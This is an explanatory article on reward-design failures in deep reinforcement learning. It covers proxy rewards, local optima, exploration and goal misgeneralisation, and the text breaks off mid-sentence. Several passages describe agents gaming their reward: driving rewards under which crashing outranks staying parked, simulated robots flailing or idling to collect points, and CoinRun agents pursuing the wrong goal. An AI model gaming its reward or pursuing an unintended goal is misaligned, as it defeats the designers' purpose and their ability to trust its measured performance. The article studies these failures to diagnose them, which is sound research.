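# Reward-design failures in deep reinforcement learning: local optima, unintended behaviour and the case of finance

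## What does a reward function do in deep reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones. When the program acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a number, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings larger numbers. A person usually has to write this rule. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in neural networks, which are functions whose output depends on a large set of adjustable weights. This lets the method handle inputs as large as every pixel on a video-game screen. Researchers have used it to play Go, control robots, cut the energy use of data centres and, more recently, manage investment portfolios.

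The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. Suppose an agent has 10,000 shares to sell within an hour and places one order a minute. The state includes the shares left, the minutes left and the recent prices. The agent gets only a partial view of the state, called an *observation*, because it cannot see what other traders intend. The action is the size of the next order, and the reward might be the cash the order brings in. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, which here lasts sixty steps. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning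 the policy is usually a neural network, so changing the network's weights changes the agent's behaviour.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ to the power *t* of its face value. The objective, in the notation of OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, is the return that a policy π earns on average:

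$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here τ is an episode produced by following π, *R* is the reward function, and *s* and *a* are states and actions. The average is needed because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher *J*.

The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, but it also changes which behaviour is best. Stanford's *0. RL Basics*, a set of course notes, puts the effective horizon at roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 10 for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the share-selling agent would earn a discounted return of about 17 cents per dollar of stock by selling evenly over the hour at full price, but 50 cents by selling everything in the first minute at half price. Even with γ =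 0.99, an immediate sale at a 20 per cent loss (80 cents) beats selling evenly at full price (about 75 cents), though no owner would want that trade. The designer could drop the discount, since the episode ends after an hour. Discounting can still return, however, because according to OpenAI, practitioners often set out to maximise the undiscounted return but use a discount factor when they estimate how good a state is.

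The reward function, together with the discount factor, ranks all possible policies from worst to best. Only this ranking determines which policies are optimal. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change it if the task can end early. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes. The best policy is to leave by the shortest path. If the designer adds 2 to each of those rewards, the robot gets +1 for every step inside, and the best policy is never to leave. If the robot instead gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discount, escaping after ten thousand steps scores the same as escaping after ten, so the reward gives no incentive to escape quickly.

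### How the agent learns from the reward

A deep agent starts with more or less random weights and improves them in a loop. The details of the loop differ between algorithms, but a common version runs as follows.

1. The agent follows its current policy for a while and records each state, action and reward.
2. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates how much better or worse the return was than the usual return from that state. This difference is the action's *advantage*.
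3. The algorithm computes a *gradient*, which gives for every weight the direction of change that would make the better-than-usual actions more probable and the worse-than-usual ones less so. It moves all the weights a small step in that direction.
4. The agent goes back to the first step with its slightly altered policy, and the loop may run for millions of steps in the environment.

In symbols, for a batch of *N* recorded steps, the gradient estimate is

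$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights and *A* for the estimated advantage. Suppose the selling agent has half its shares left and usually raises $50,000 from that point. This time it places one very large order, the price drops, and it ends up with $48,000. The advantage is −$2,000, and the update makes such an order less probable in similar states.

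That formula does not include the designer's purpose, and the reward affects the weights only through *A*. After training, the policy runs without any reward but keeps the tendencies that past rewards produced. The agent normally cannot change the reward rule. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* places the computation of the reward in the environment, outside the agent, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

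In most modern algorithms, the "usual return" in the second step comes from a second network, the *critic*, which estimates future return. The value of the present state should equal the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state, so the algorithm trains the critic by adjusting its weights to shrink any gap between the two. With a critic, an early action can get credit for a much later reward, and learning need not wait for the episode to end. But the policy now depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

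Two algorithms recur in the research on reward failures. The first is *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, which follows the loop above but limits how much it can gain by moving the policy far on one batch of data. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) divide the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and remove any gain from pushing this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. They tested PPO with and without the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using the same reward functions and scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with that band averaged 0.82. Without any limit, it averaged −0.39, mostly because it ended up far worse than random on one running task.

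*Deep deterministic policy gradient*, or DDPG, is for actions that vary continuously, such as the torque on a joint or the share of a portfolio to put into bonds. One network, the actor, outputs a single action for each state. Another, the critic, estimates the return of that action, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise that estimate. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) had the agent store its experience in a buffer and trained both networks on random samples from it, so that the agent could keep learning from old experience. Because the actor is trained to raise the critic's estimate rather than the reward itself, errors in the critic can cause errors in behaviour. Lillicrap and colleagues found that the estimates matched actual returns closely on simple tasks and less well on harder ones, though the agents often still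 learned good policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists overestimated values and sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings that the designer fixes before training, among the algorithm's known weaknesses.

The agent learns from what it has tried. If it has never split a large sale into small orders, it has no data on how well that works, and the critic can only extrapolate. The agent therefore needs *exploration*, which means taking some actions that do not currently look best to learn what they lead to. A PPO agent explores because it draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and designers can add a bonus that keeps those probabilities from concentrating on one action too early. DDPG does not choose actions at random, so Lillicrap and colleagues added random noise to the actor's output during training.

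Because agents explore at random, results vary between training runs. In the same experiments, some runs on a car-racing game produced agents that could complete a lap, while in others, with the same algorithm and reward, the agents never learned to drive sensibly. Training can also settle in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher.

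### Sparse, dense, true and proxy rewards

The difficulty of exploration depends heavily on how often the reward is informative. A *sparse* reward is zero except at rare events, such as winning a game or escaping from a maze. A *dense* reward, such as the distance a walking robot has just covered, is informative at nearly every step. Suppose an agent must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, before it receives any reward. Acting at random, it will succeed about once in a million episodes. Until then every return is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which actions are better.

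Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Soar in Turbulent Environments*, ran into this with a simulated glider that had to gain height in rising air. They first gave it a reward at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground and zero at all other times. That is about as direct a statement of the aim as one could write, and with flights of realistic length the glider did not learn. What worked best was a reward at every second that combined the vertical speed of the wind with its vertical acceleration. After a few hundred flights of two and a half minutes each, the glider was spiralling upwards inside the columns of warm air. (The agent used a lookup table instead of a neural network, but a deep agent faces the same difficulty.)

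The researchers wanted the glider to gain height, but they rewarded it for vertical wind, which tends to lead to height. The *true reward* measures what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down, and the *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on. One reason to use a proxy, as with the glider, is that the true reward may give too little signal to learn from. Designers often keep the original reward and add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called *reward shaping*.

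The other reason is that the true aim may be hard to measure. Sutton and Barto require that an agent be able to measure its success explicitly and frequently. A chess program can easily measure success explicitly because the rules determine who has won, but a household robot can't, because nobody has a formula for a well-kept home. The owner of the share-selling agent wants a good price, but presumably also wants the agent to obey market rules and avoid damaging the next day's trading. The cash received within the hour measures only the price. Real tasks frequently combine both problems. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the available reward in many practical tasks is sparse, delayed, coarse or an imperfect proxy for the intended objective.

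A proxy can help an agent learn, as it did for the glider, which learned more from the proxy than from the altitude it was supposed to gain. But a proxy can also favour the wrong policies. Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants and leave open how to achieve it. For example, a designer who wants a chess program to learn faster might reward it for capturing pieces. Captures often help to win, but the program may learn to take pieces even when this loses the game. When the difference between the proxy and the true reward changes which policies score best, the reward is *misspecified*. Training may then lead to *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but does badly on the true one.

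An agent can fail because the best policy under its written reward is not the one its designer wanted, or because training did not find that best policy. The first problem depends on the reward function and the discount factor, and in principle it can be identified without training anything. The second depends on exploration, the critic, the size of the updates and chance, and it can arise even when the reward is perfect. Either problem could lead the selling agent to dump all 10,000 shares in the first minute. Its designer may have set the discount factor γ to 0.9, in which case the agent has learned its objective well. Or the objective may have been sound, but the agent never tried a long run of small orders and training settled on the dump.

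## How can one tell a stuck agent from a badly written reward?

To find out which of the two problems made the selling agent dump its shares, a designer needs to know what the best policy under the written reward would have done. In a very small task, the designer can compute that policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, distinguishes a stuck agent from a badly written reward using a teaching tool for undergraduates. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is in the bottom-right corner, eight steps away. Two other cells are pits, each four steps from the start. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal and normally −10 for falling into a pit, and either ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Jueng then changed only the pit reward, first to +5 and later to +20.

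The best policy under each version takes only a little arithmetic. An agent that walks straight to the goal pays 0.1 seven times and collects 10 on the eighth step, so its discounted return from the start is

$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\sum_{t=0}^{6}0.95^{t} + 0.95^{7}\times 10 = -0.603 + 6.983 = 6.38$$

An agent that walks straight into a pit pays 0.1 three times and collects the pit's reward *R* on the fourth step:

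$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^{2}) + 0.95^{3}R = -0.2853 + 0.8574\,R$$

With *R* = 5 the pit is worth about 4.0, so the goal is still the better destination. With *R* = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, and the best policy is to jump in. The two routes are equal when *R* = (6.38 + 0.2853)/0.8574, which is 7.774. (Without discounting, the pit would have to pay 9.6 to match the goal. If it paid 9, the discount factor alone would decide which route was best.)

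Jueng trained the agent with *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates of the return that follows each move from each cell. After every step, the algorithm shifts the estimate for the move just made towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next cell. The agent usually made the move with the highest estimate, but 30 per cent of the time it moved at random. Jueng trained it for 600 episodes with each of ten *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The agent learned to go to the pit in all ten runs, both with the pit at +20 and with the pit at +5.

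At +20 the agent had found the best policy for a bad reward, but at +5 it had learned a policy that scored 4.0 when 6.38 was possible. Every training episode ended in a pit, which was closer than the goal, so the agent had little chance to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng admits first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

This small classroom example shows that the same behaviour can require opposite repairs. At +5, enough exploration would fix the problem without any change to the reward, whereas at +20, better exploration would only lead the agent to the pit more reliably. The example uses a table of a hundred numbers instead of a deep network, so it is not evidence of how often deep agents fail in either way.

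### Four outcomes, and one that looks like success

Whether the written reward is right and whether training succeeds are separate questions, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Training finds the best policy, or nearly | Training stops at a worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| **The wanted behaviour scores best under the written reward** | The agent does what the designer wanted | The agent is stuck (the pit at +5) |
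| **Some other behaviour scores best** | Reward hacking (the pit at +20) | Both faults at once |

The +5 reward for a pit was a bad idea because it created the trap. But it does not count as misspecification in the sense used here, because it did not change which policy scores best.

When both faults occur at once, one can hide the other. Suppose the pit with the +20 reward were far beyond the goal. The agent might settle on the goal and appear well behaved until it found the pit through longer training or a better algorithm.

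Readers often can't tell from published results which fault an agent has. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training agents to drive and studied ten of them closely. Eight of those ten used shaped rewards, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane, and only three of the eight reported their agents' return. If a paper reports frequent crashes but not the return, a reader can't tell whether the reward tolerated crashes or the agent had learned badly.

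The table does not cover *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is right and the agent scores well throughout training, but in new situations it uses its skills to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured learning one over the other. The failure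 became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a second early example, in an agent that nobody had built to show the problem. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not told, earning a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had the company of an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, kept collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so in principle it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside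 down, it got stuck in one place. Losing a skill in this way usually does less damage than keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can both look like an agent competently doing the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by the agent's score on the written reward. An agent that hacks its reward scores high while misbehaving, whereas the coin-ignoring agent scores badly on the new levels. A stuck agent also scores below what is possible, but does so during training, where the designer could in principle notice.

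In practice, a stuck agent can be hard to distinguish from one that has learned a stand-in for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which only a small fraction α of the levels separates the two goals. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α on average. With α at 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.01, which ordinary training may never correct. Strictly speaking, such an agent is slightly stuck, but its training score looks fine. In two of the paper's three maze games, agents trained in the standard way kept misgeneralising until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

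More recent work suggests that the stand-in goals depend on the agent's whole training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. By giving each object a single score per agent, they could predict which object the agent would pick more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. After the second round of training, the agents were still somewhat attracted to features of their first goal, even when the second reward had nothing to do with those features. Someone who checked only the latest reward and training score would miss this.

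It is unclear how common goal misgeneralisation is outside such experiments. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were built to show it, and so are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

### What to do when nobody can compute the best policy

Jueng could compute the best policy because the grid has only 25 cells. A task whose state is a video-game screen or an order book has far too many states for that, so the designer of a deep agent has to rely on partial tests. Each can rule something out, but none settles the matter alone. (A broker-trader experiment, discussed later with other trading agents, applies these tests in a financial setting.)

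The easiest test is to score the wanted behaviour under the written reward. The designer scripts or demonstrates that behaviour and compares its total reward with the agent's. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the selling agent scores higher by dumping everything at half price than by selling evenly, so the reward is badly written and better training will not help. With no discounting (γ = 1), selling evenly scores twice as much as dumping, so an agent that dumps is stuck. The reward may still be badly written, though, because a behaviour nobody has thought of might score higher than either. The comparison also has to use the discount factor from training, because a different one can change which behaviour scores higher.

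Knox and colleagues applied this test to the driving rewards without training an agent. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten closely studied papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed scored higher.

The remaining two rewards passed, so the researchers tried a more demanding version that also includes a successful trip. They looked for the probability *p* of arriving safely at which setting out scores the same as staying parked:

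$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where *G* is the return. Suppose arriving scores 100, crashing halfway scores −50 and staying parked scores 0. Then *p* is one third, and an agent that crashes on six trips out of ten still outranks one that never leaves. By this measure, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety is hardly the standard.)

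When an agent already behaves oddly, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded episode, changing it as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, and scoring both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

If the wanted behaviour does score higher than what the agent learned, the network may be unable to produce it. The designer can check by training the same network directly on examples of the wanted actions, with the same observations as input. If it can't reproduce them, the network may be too small, or the observations may lack something the demonstrator knew. For example, a trader who demonstrates good sales while watching the news is using information that an agent with only prices doesn't have. If the network does reproduce the actions, its size and inputs are probably adequate, but it should still be run in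 the environment, since small errors can lead it into states that the examples never covered. This test doesn't use the reward, so it can't show whether the reward is right.

As another test, the designer can take a network trained in this way and continue training it on the written reward. If the agent drifts away from the wanted behaviour and its return rises, the reward favours different behaviour. If it keeps the wanted behaviour and earns more than the original agent did, the original agent's problem was finding that behaviour. If it drifts away and its return falls, the updates are making the policy worse, perhaps because a new critic is giving poor estimates. The designer can reduce that risk by training the critic on the wanted policy before letting the policy change.

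An agent that sticks to the wanted behaviour is weaker evidence of a good reward than it may seem, because that behaviour can be a local optimum under a bad reward. In the grid where falling into a pit earns +20, an agent that started on the route to the goal and explored very little might never fall into a pit, and would keep collecting 6.38 when 16.86 was available. The designer would then wrongly conclude that the reward was fine.

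A simple test is to repeat the training with different seeds. If one run earns much more than the others on the same reward, the others have failed to find a better policy. Agreement between runs proves very little, because runs that all start near the same trap can all fall into it. Jueng's agent ended in the pit in ten runs out of ten whether or not the reward was at fault, and Langosco and colleagues found the same goal misgeneralisation across several seeds.

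A more useful test is often to change how much the agent explores and leave the reward alone. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives an early example from the Atari game Seaquest. An agent using a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network, stayed in a local optimum when its rate of random actions was fixed. It escaped when a simple rule raised that rate during training. Such an improvement shows that the agent had been stuck. If there is no improvement, the agent may still be stuck, because the extra exploration may have been too small or of the wrong kind. Poor performance may also come from a programming mistake. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) lists missing exploration code and badly chosen exploration rates among the faults that lower an agent's average reward.

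Even when training is clearly to blame, the agent may have failed to find good behaviour or failed to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, separates the two by comparing the best experience an agent generated during training with the average performance of the policy it learned. A large gap means that the agent found good behaviour but did not learn to repeat it, while a small gap suggests that exploration is the problem. Across several environments and algorithms, Berseth found that the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. If so, more exploration is often the wrong remedy. However, when results depend heavily on chance, the best episode may just have been lucky, so a trading agent's most profitable day is a poor guide to what it could earn on average.

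The comparison must also be combined with the other tests, because the best return seen so far is only a lower limit on what is possible. In Jueng's grid, the gap would be close to zero with the pit at +5, because no episode ever reached the goal and the agent had seen nothing better than the pit. The gap would also be close to zero with the pit at +20, where nothing better exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the best return seen on a level to estimate how far an agent fell short. In their most complex game, where agents rarely earned a high return by chance, the estimate was misleading enough that one of their methods did worse than standard training. Calculating the optimum exactly, which was possible in their small mazes, worked much better.

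None of these tests will reveal goal misgeneralisation if the designer runs them only in the training situations, where the agent does everything right. The designer has to guess what else the agent might have learned and build situations in which the two goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right by making the wall passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had given its highest value to the spot just before the wall, so its estimates would have wrongly suggested that the wall was the goal.

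## Why do agents settle for a poor strategy when the reward is right?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from the episodes its own policy produces, so its current behaviour determines what it can learn next. A program that learns to recognise animals from labelled photographs, by contrast, sees the same photographs however badly it does. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ray Interference* that an incompetent agent won't generate much useful training data.

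An early, modest reward can make the problem worse. Training makes the actions that led to it more probable and all others rarer, including the first moves of any better strategy, so the next batch of data is more one-sided than the last. Nothing in the training loop checks whether a better strategy exists. Jueng's agent got stuck this way when the pit gave a reward of +5.

### A trap with an exact threshold

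Suppose an agent can stop at once and collect 1, or set out on a task of *n* steps that pays 10 at the end. If it gives up partway, it gets nothing. To keep the policy down to one number, let the agent continue with the same probability *p* at every step, and ignore discounting. It stops at once with probability 1 − *p* and finishes with probability *p* to the power *n*, so its average return is

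$$J(p) = (1-p) + 10\,p^{n}$$

The best policy is *p* = 1, which earns 10. The reward is therefore right, since finishing scores ten times as much as stopping. Whether training gets there depends on the slope:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = -1 + 10\,n\,p^{\,n-1}$$

The −1 is what the agent loses by stopping less often, and it is the same for every *p*. The other term is what it gains by finishing more often. That gain is tiny when *p* is small, because continuing at one step only pays if the agent also continues at all the others. The two terms cancel at

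$$p^{*} = \left(\frac{1}{10\,n}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

which is about 0.38 for five steps and 0.60 for ten. Gradient ascent from below that point takes *p* down to 0, and from above it takes *p* up to 1.

An untrained agent that chooses evenly starts at *p* = 0.5. On the five-step task, it finishes once in 32 episodes, the slope is +2.1, and it learns to finish. On the ten-step task, it finishes once in 1,024 episodes, the slope is −0.8, and it learns to stop, collecting a reward of 1 per episode for the rest of training. The rewards and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come from the length of the task.

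Giving each step its own probability doesn't remove the trap. An agent that always stops at the first step never reaches the later ones, so it gets no data for improving its choices there. As long as its chance of completing the rest is below one in ten, setting out has a lower expected reward than the 1 it gets for stopping. Starting some episodes near the end would help. At the last step, continuing gives a reward of 10 and giving up gives 0, so the agent quickly learns to continue. Continuing from the previous step then becomes worthwhile, and so on back to the start.

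Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, for policies stored in a table, gradient ascent with exact gradients reaches the best policy if training episodes can begin in every state. They also construct a task in which episodes never begin in some states and training settles on a suboptimal policy.

### Strict local optima and plateaus

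In the example, any small increase in *p* from 0 lowers the return, so *p* = 0 is a strict local optimum and more training of the same kind can't help. On a *plateau*, the gradient points the right way but is almost zero, so the agent would improve if it trained for long enough.

Plateaus come from the way most deep agents produce probabilities. The network outputs a score for each action, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. With two actions, let θ be the difference between their scores, *p* the probability of the better action, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the two rewards. Then

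$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

If the better action pays 10 more, the gradient is 2.5 at *p* = 0.5 and only 0.01 at *p* = 0.001. A real agent also has to estimate this gradient from samples. At *p* = 0.001, a batch of 100 choices has a 90 per cent chance of missing the better action entirely, in which case the data contain no evidence that it pays more.

Mei and colleagues show that a small change in an agent's starting policy can greatly slow its learning. Their agent has three actions, which pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When it started with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent for these actions, it was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it came to favour the action that pays 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The gradient for each action's score is the action's probability times its advantage, which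 is its reward minus the policy's average reward. At the bad start the average is 0.149, so the gradient is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376 for the second-best, over four times as much. Once the second-best action dominates, the best one has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a very small probability, so its score rises slowly. Mei and colleagues used exact gradients, so sampling error did not cause the delay.

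Even when training is proven to succeed eventually, it may take too long to be useful. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks on which the number of updates needed to converge is the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). This holds even with exact gradients and a favourable start. The result is a worst case, so it doesn't tell us how long ordinary tasks take.

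Neural networks add another source of plateaus because they use the same weights for different skills. Schaul and colleagues studied a very small problem with two situations, each with its own correct action. Let *u* be the agent's success rate in one situation. When the agent learns from its own behaviour, the push to improve is proportional to *u*(1 − *u*), whereas with a teacher who supplies the right answers it is proportional to 1 − *u*. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the push is therefore a hundred times weaker without the teacher. Progress in one situation can also lower the success rate in the other through the shared weights, so the agent masters one skill and then has to learn the other almost from scratch. With eight situations, they found that each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before. The effect disappeared when each situation had its own network or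 when the agent collected its data by acting uniformly at random.

### How small costs teach an agent to quit or do nothing

A sparse reward rarely gives the agent any feedback. A reward is *deceptive* when its feedback is misleading, so that changes that increase the reward lead away from the best policy. The payment of 1 for stopping is deceptive. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. If its designers also penalise damage to the robot, it may learn not to explore, because early on it is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone.

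A penalty for each step is a common reason agents settle for a poor strategy. Suppose a robot has 200 steps to find a door. It loses 0.1 points per step and gets 10 for reaching the door, and the episode ends early if it leaves the room by the wrong side. A robot that knows the way needs 20 steps and scores 8, so the reward correctly favours finding the door. A beginner might find the door in one episode out of five, after 100 steps on average, scoring zero. In the other four it wanders until time runs out and scores −20, so its average is −16. Leaving by the wrong side after three steps scores −0.3, so training pushes the beginner towards doing that. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, reports a case he heard from a colleague but had not seen himself, in which an agent learned to leave a room for this reason.

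Penalties on actions tend to make agents idle. A walking robot rewarded for forward speed and penalised for motor effort gains nothing on average from random movements but is penalised for every one, so the easiest way for it to improve is to move less. *Benchmarking Recent Progress in Deep RL for Continuous Control* (2017) quotes the designers of a set of such tasks, who penalised both effort and falling over and reported local optima such as "staying at the origin or diving forward slowly". A trading agent that pays a fee on each order is in a similar position, because its first random trades lose the fee on average.

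The video game Pitfall combines sparse and deceptive rewards. Its 32 treasures are scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose the player a few points. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the standard algorithms learned to stand still or to walk back and forth near the start, which scores about zero out of a possible 112,000. The usual remedy for sparse rewards is shaping, which has its own risks, covered in the next section.

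### What simulated robots showed

Irpan's essay, written while he was working on robotics at Google, is probably the best-known account of these failures. It describes a run of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for its forward speed, in which the agent learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that the agent first discovered, through random movement, that falling forward earned more than standing still. It then found that one strong push turned the fall into a flip, which earned a bit more. Once it was landing on its back every time, learning to slide along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

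Irpan argues that reward hacking "is the exception" and that poor local optima are much more common. He based this on his own experience as of 2018 rather than a count, and his story about the cheetah is a reconstruction. He did, however, count failures when he trained an agent to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest standard tasks, with a reward that rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. Three of the ten runs failed, although they differed only in the random seed.

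In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of variation more carefully. They trained HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, so some of the improvements those papers reported may have been luck.

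Local optima can produce this pattern. Suppose different seeds start the ten-step task at values of *p* between 0.5 and 0.7. About half the runs start below 0.60 and end up earning 1, while the rest end up earning 10. The average is about 5.5, but no run earns that amount. Variation between seeds doesn't prove that the worse runs are stuck at a local optimum, though, because a run on a long plateau or one with an unstable critic would also lag behind.

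Henderson and colleagues could identify the traps in two of their other tasks by watching the robots. Swimmer is a simulated snake-like robot that should swim forward, but it can earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. PPO averaged 107 on this task and TRPO averaged 214. A learning curve that climbs to 130 looks like progress, and only a video shows that the robot isn't swimming. Hopper is a one-legged robot that gets a bonus for every step it stays upright, and the DDPG agents learned to collect the bonus until the episode ended instead of hopping forward.

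### Exploring on purpose

The simplest remedy is to make the agent take more random actions. That worked for the Seaquest agent described earlier, but it often isn't enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that uses a deep Q-network to tune the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm. The researchers tried making 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of its actions random. With the original reward, the agent's hitting rate, their measure of success, never rose above 0.1, and its policy developed in almost the same way at all four levels.

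The exploration bonus mentioned earlier for PPO rewards *entropy*, which is largest when all actions are equally probable. Consider adding it to the ten-step task:

$$J(p) + \tau\,\big[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where τ sets its strength. With τ = 0.5, an agent that starts at *p* = 0.5 no longer sinks to 0 but comes to rest at about 0.12. At that value it completes all ten steps less than once in a billion episodes. A stronger bonus doesn't solve the problem either, because it only pulls *p* towards 0.5, and the threshold is 0.60. Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus speeds up training even with exact gradients, so it is useful on plateaus. They also note that it takes no account of what the agent has yet to learn, and so doesn't direct it towards anything in particular.

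*Intrinsic motivation* directs exploration by giving the agent extra reward for reaching states it has seldom visited or can't yet predict. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *novelty search* goes further by ignoring the task reward during the search and keeping the behaviours that differ most from earlier ones. A deceptive reward then can't misdirect the search, but in a large environment the search can spend most of its time on new but useless behaviour.

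Ecoffet and colleagues identify two weaknesses in intrinsic motivation. The first is *detachment*, in which an agent leaves a region before fully exploring it and fails to return. The bonus for the region runs out as the agent visits it, so the agent may have no incentive to go back, and further training may have erased what its network learned about the route. The second is *derailment*, in which the agent keeps taking random actions on the way to a promising place and so may never arrive. If a state lies 100 exact moves away and each move has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the agent gets there in about 0.6 per cent of attempts.

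The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the moves that led there. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that shrink to the same image as one place. It picks a place from the archive, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, and only then tries random actions. It adds any new place to the archive, and replaces the stored route to an old place when it finds a better one. Finally, a neural network learns from the best routes how to play the game when it includes randomness. In effect, Go-Explore starts episodes partway through the task, which would have rescued the agent on the ten-step task.

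Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, tested it on eleven Atari games that were known to be hard to explore or on which earlier algorithms still scored below humans. It beat the average human score on all eleven and the best earlier result on ten, with a tie at the maximum score on the other. Four of the games show the size of the difference:

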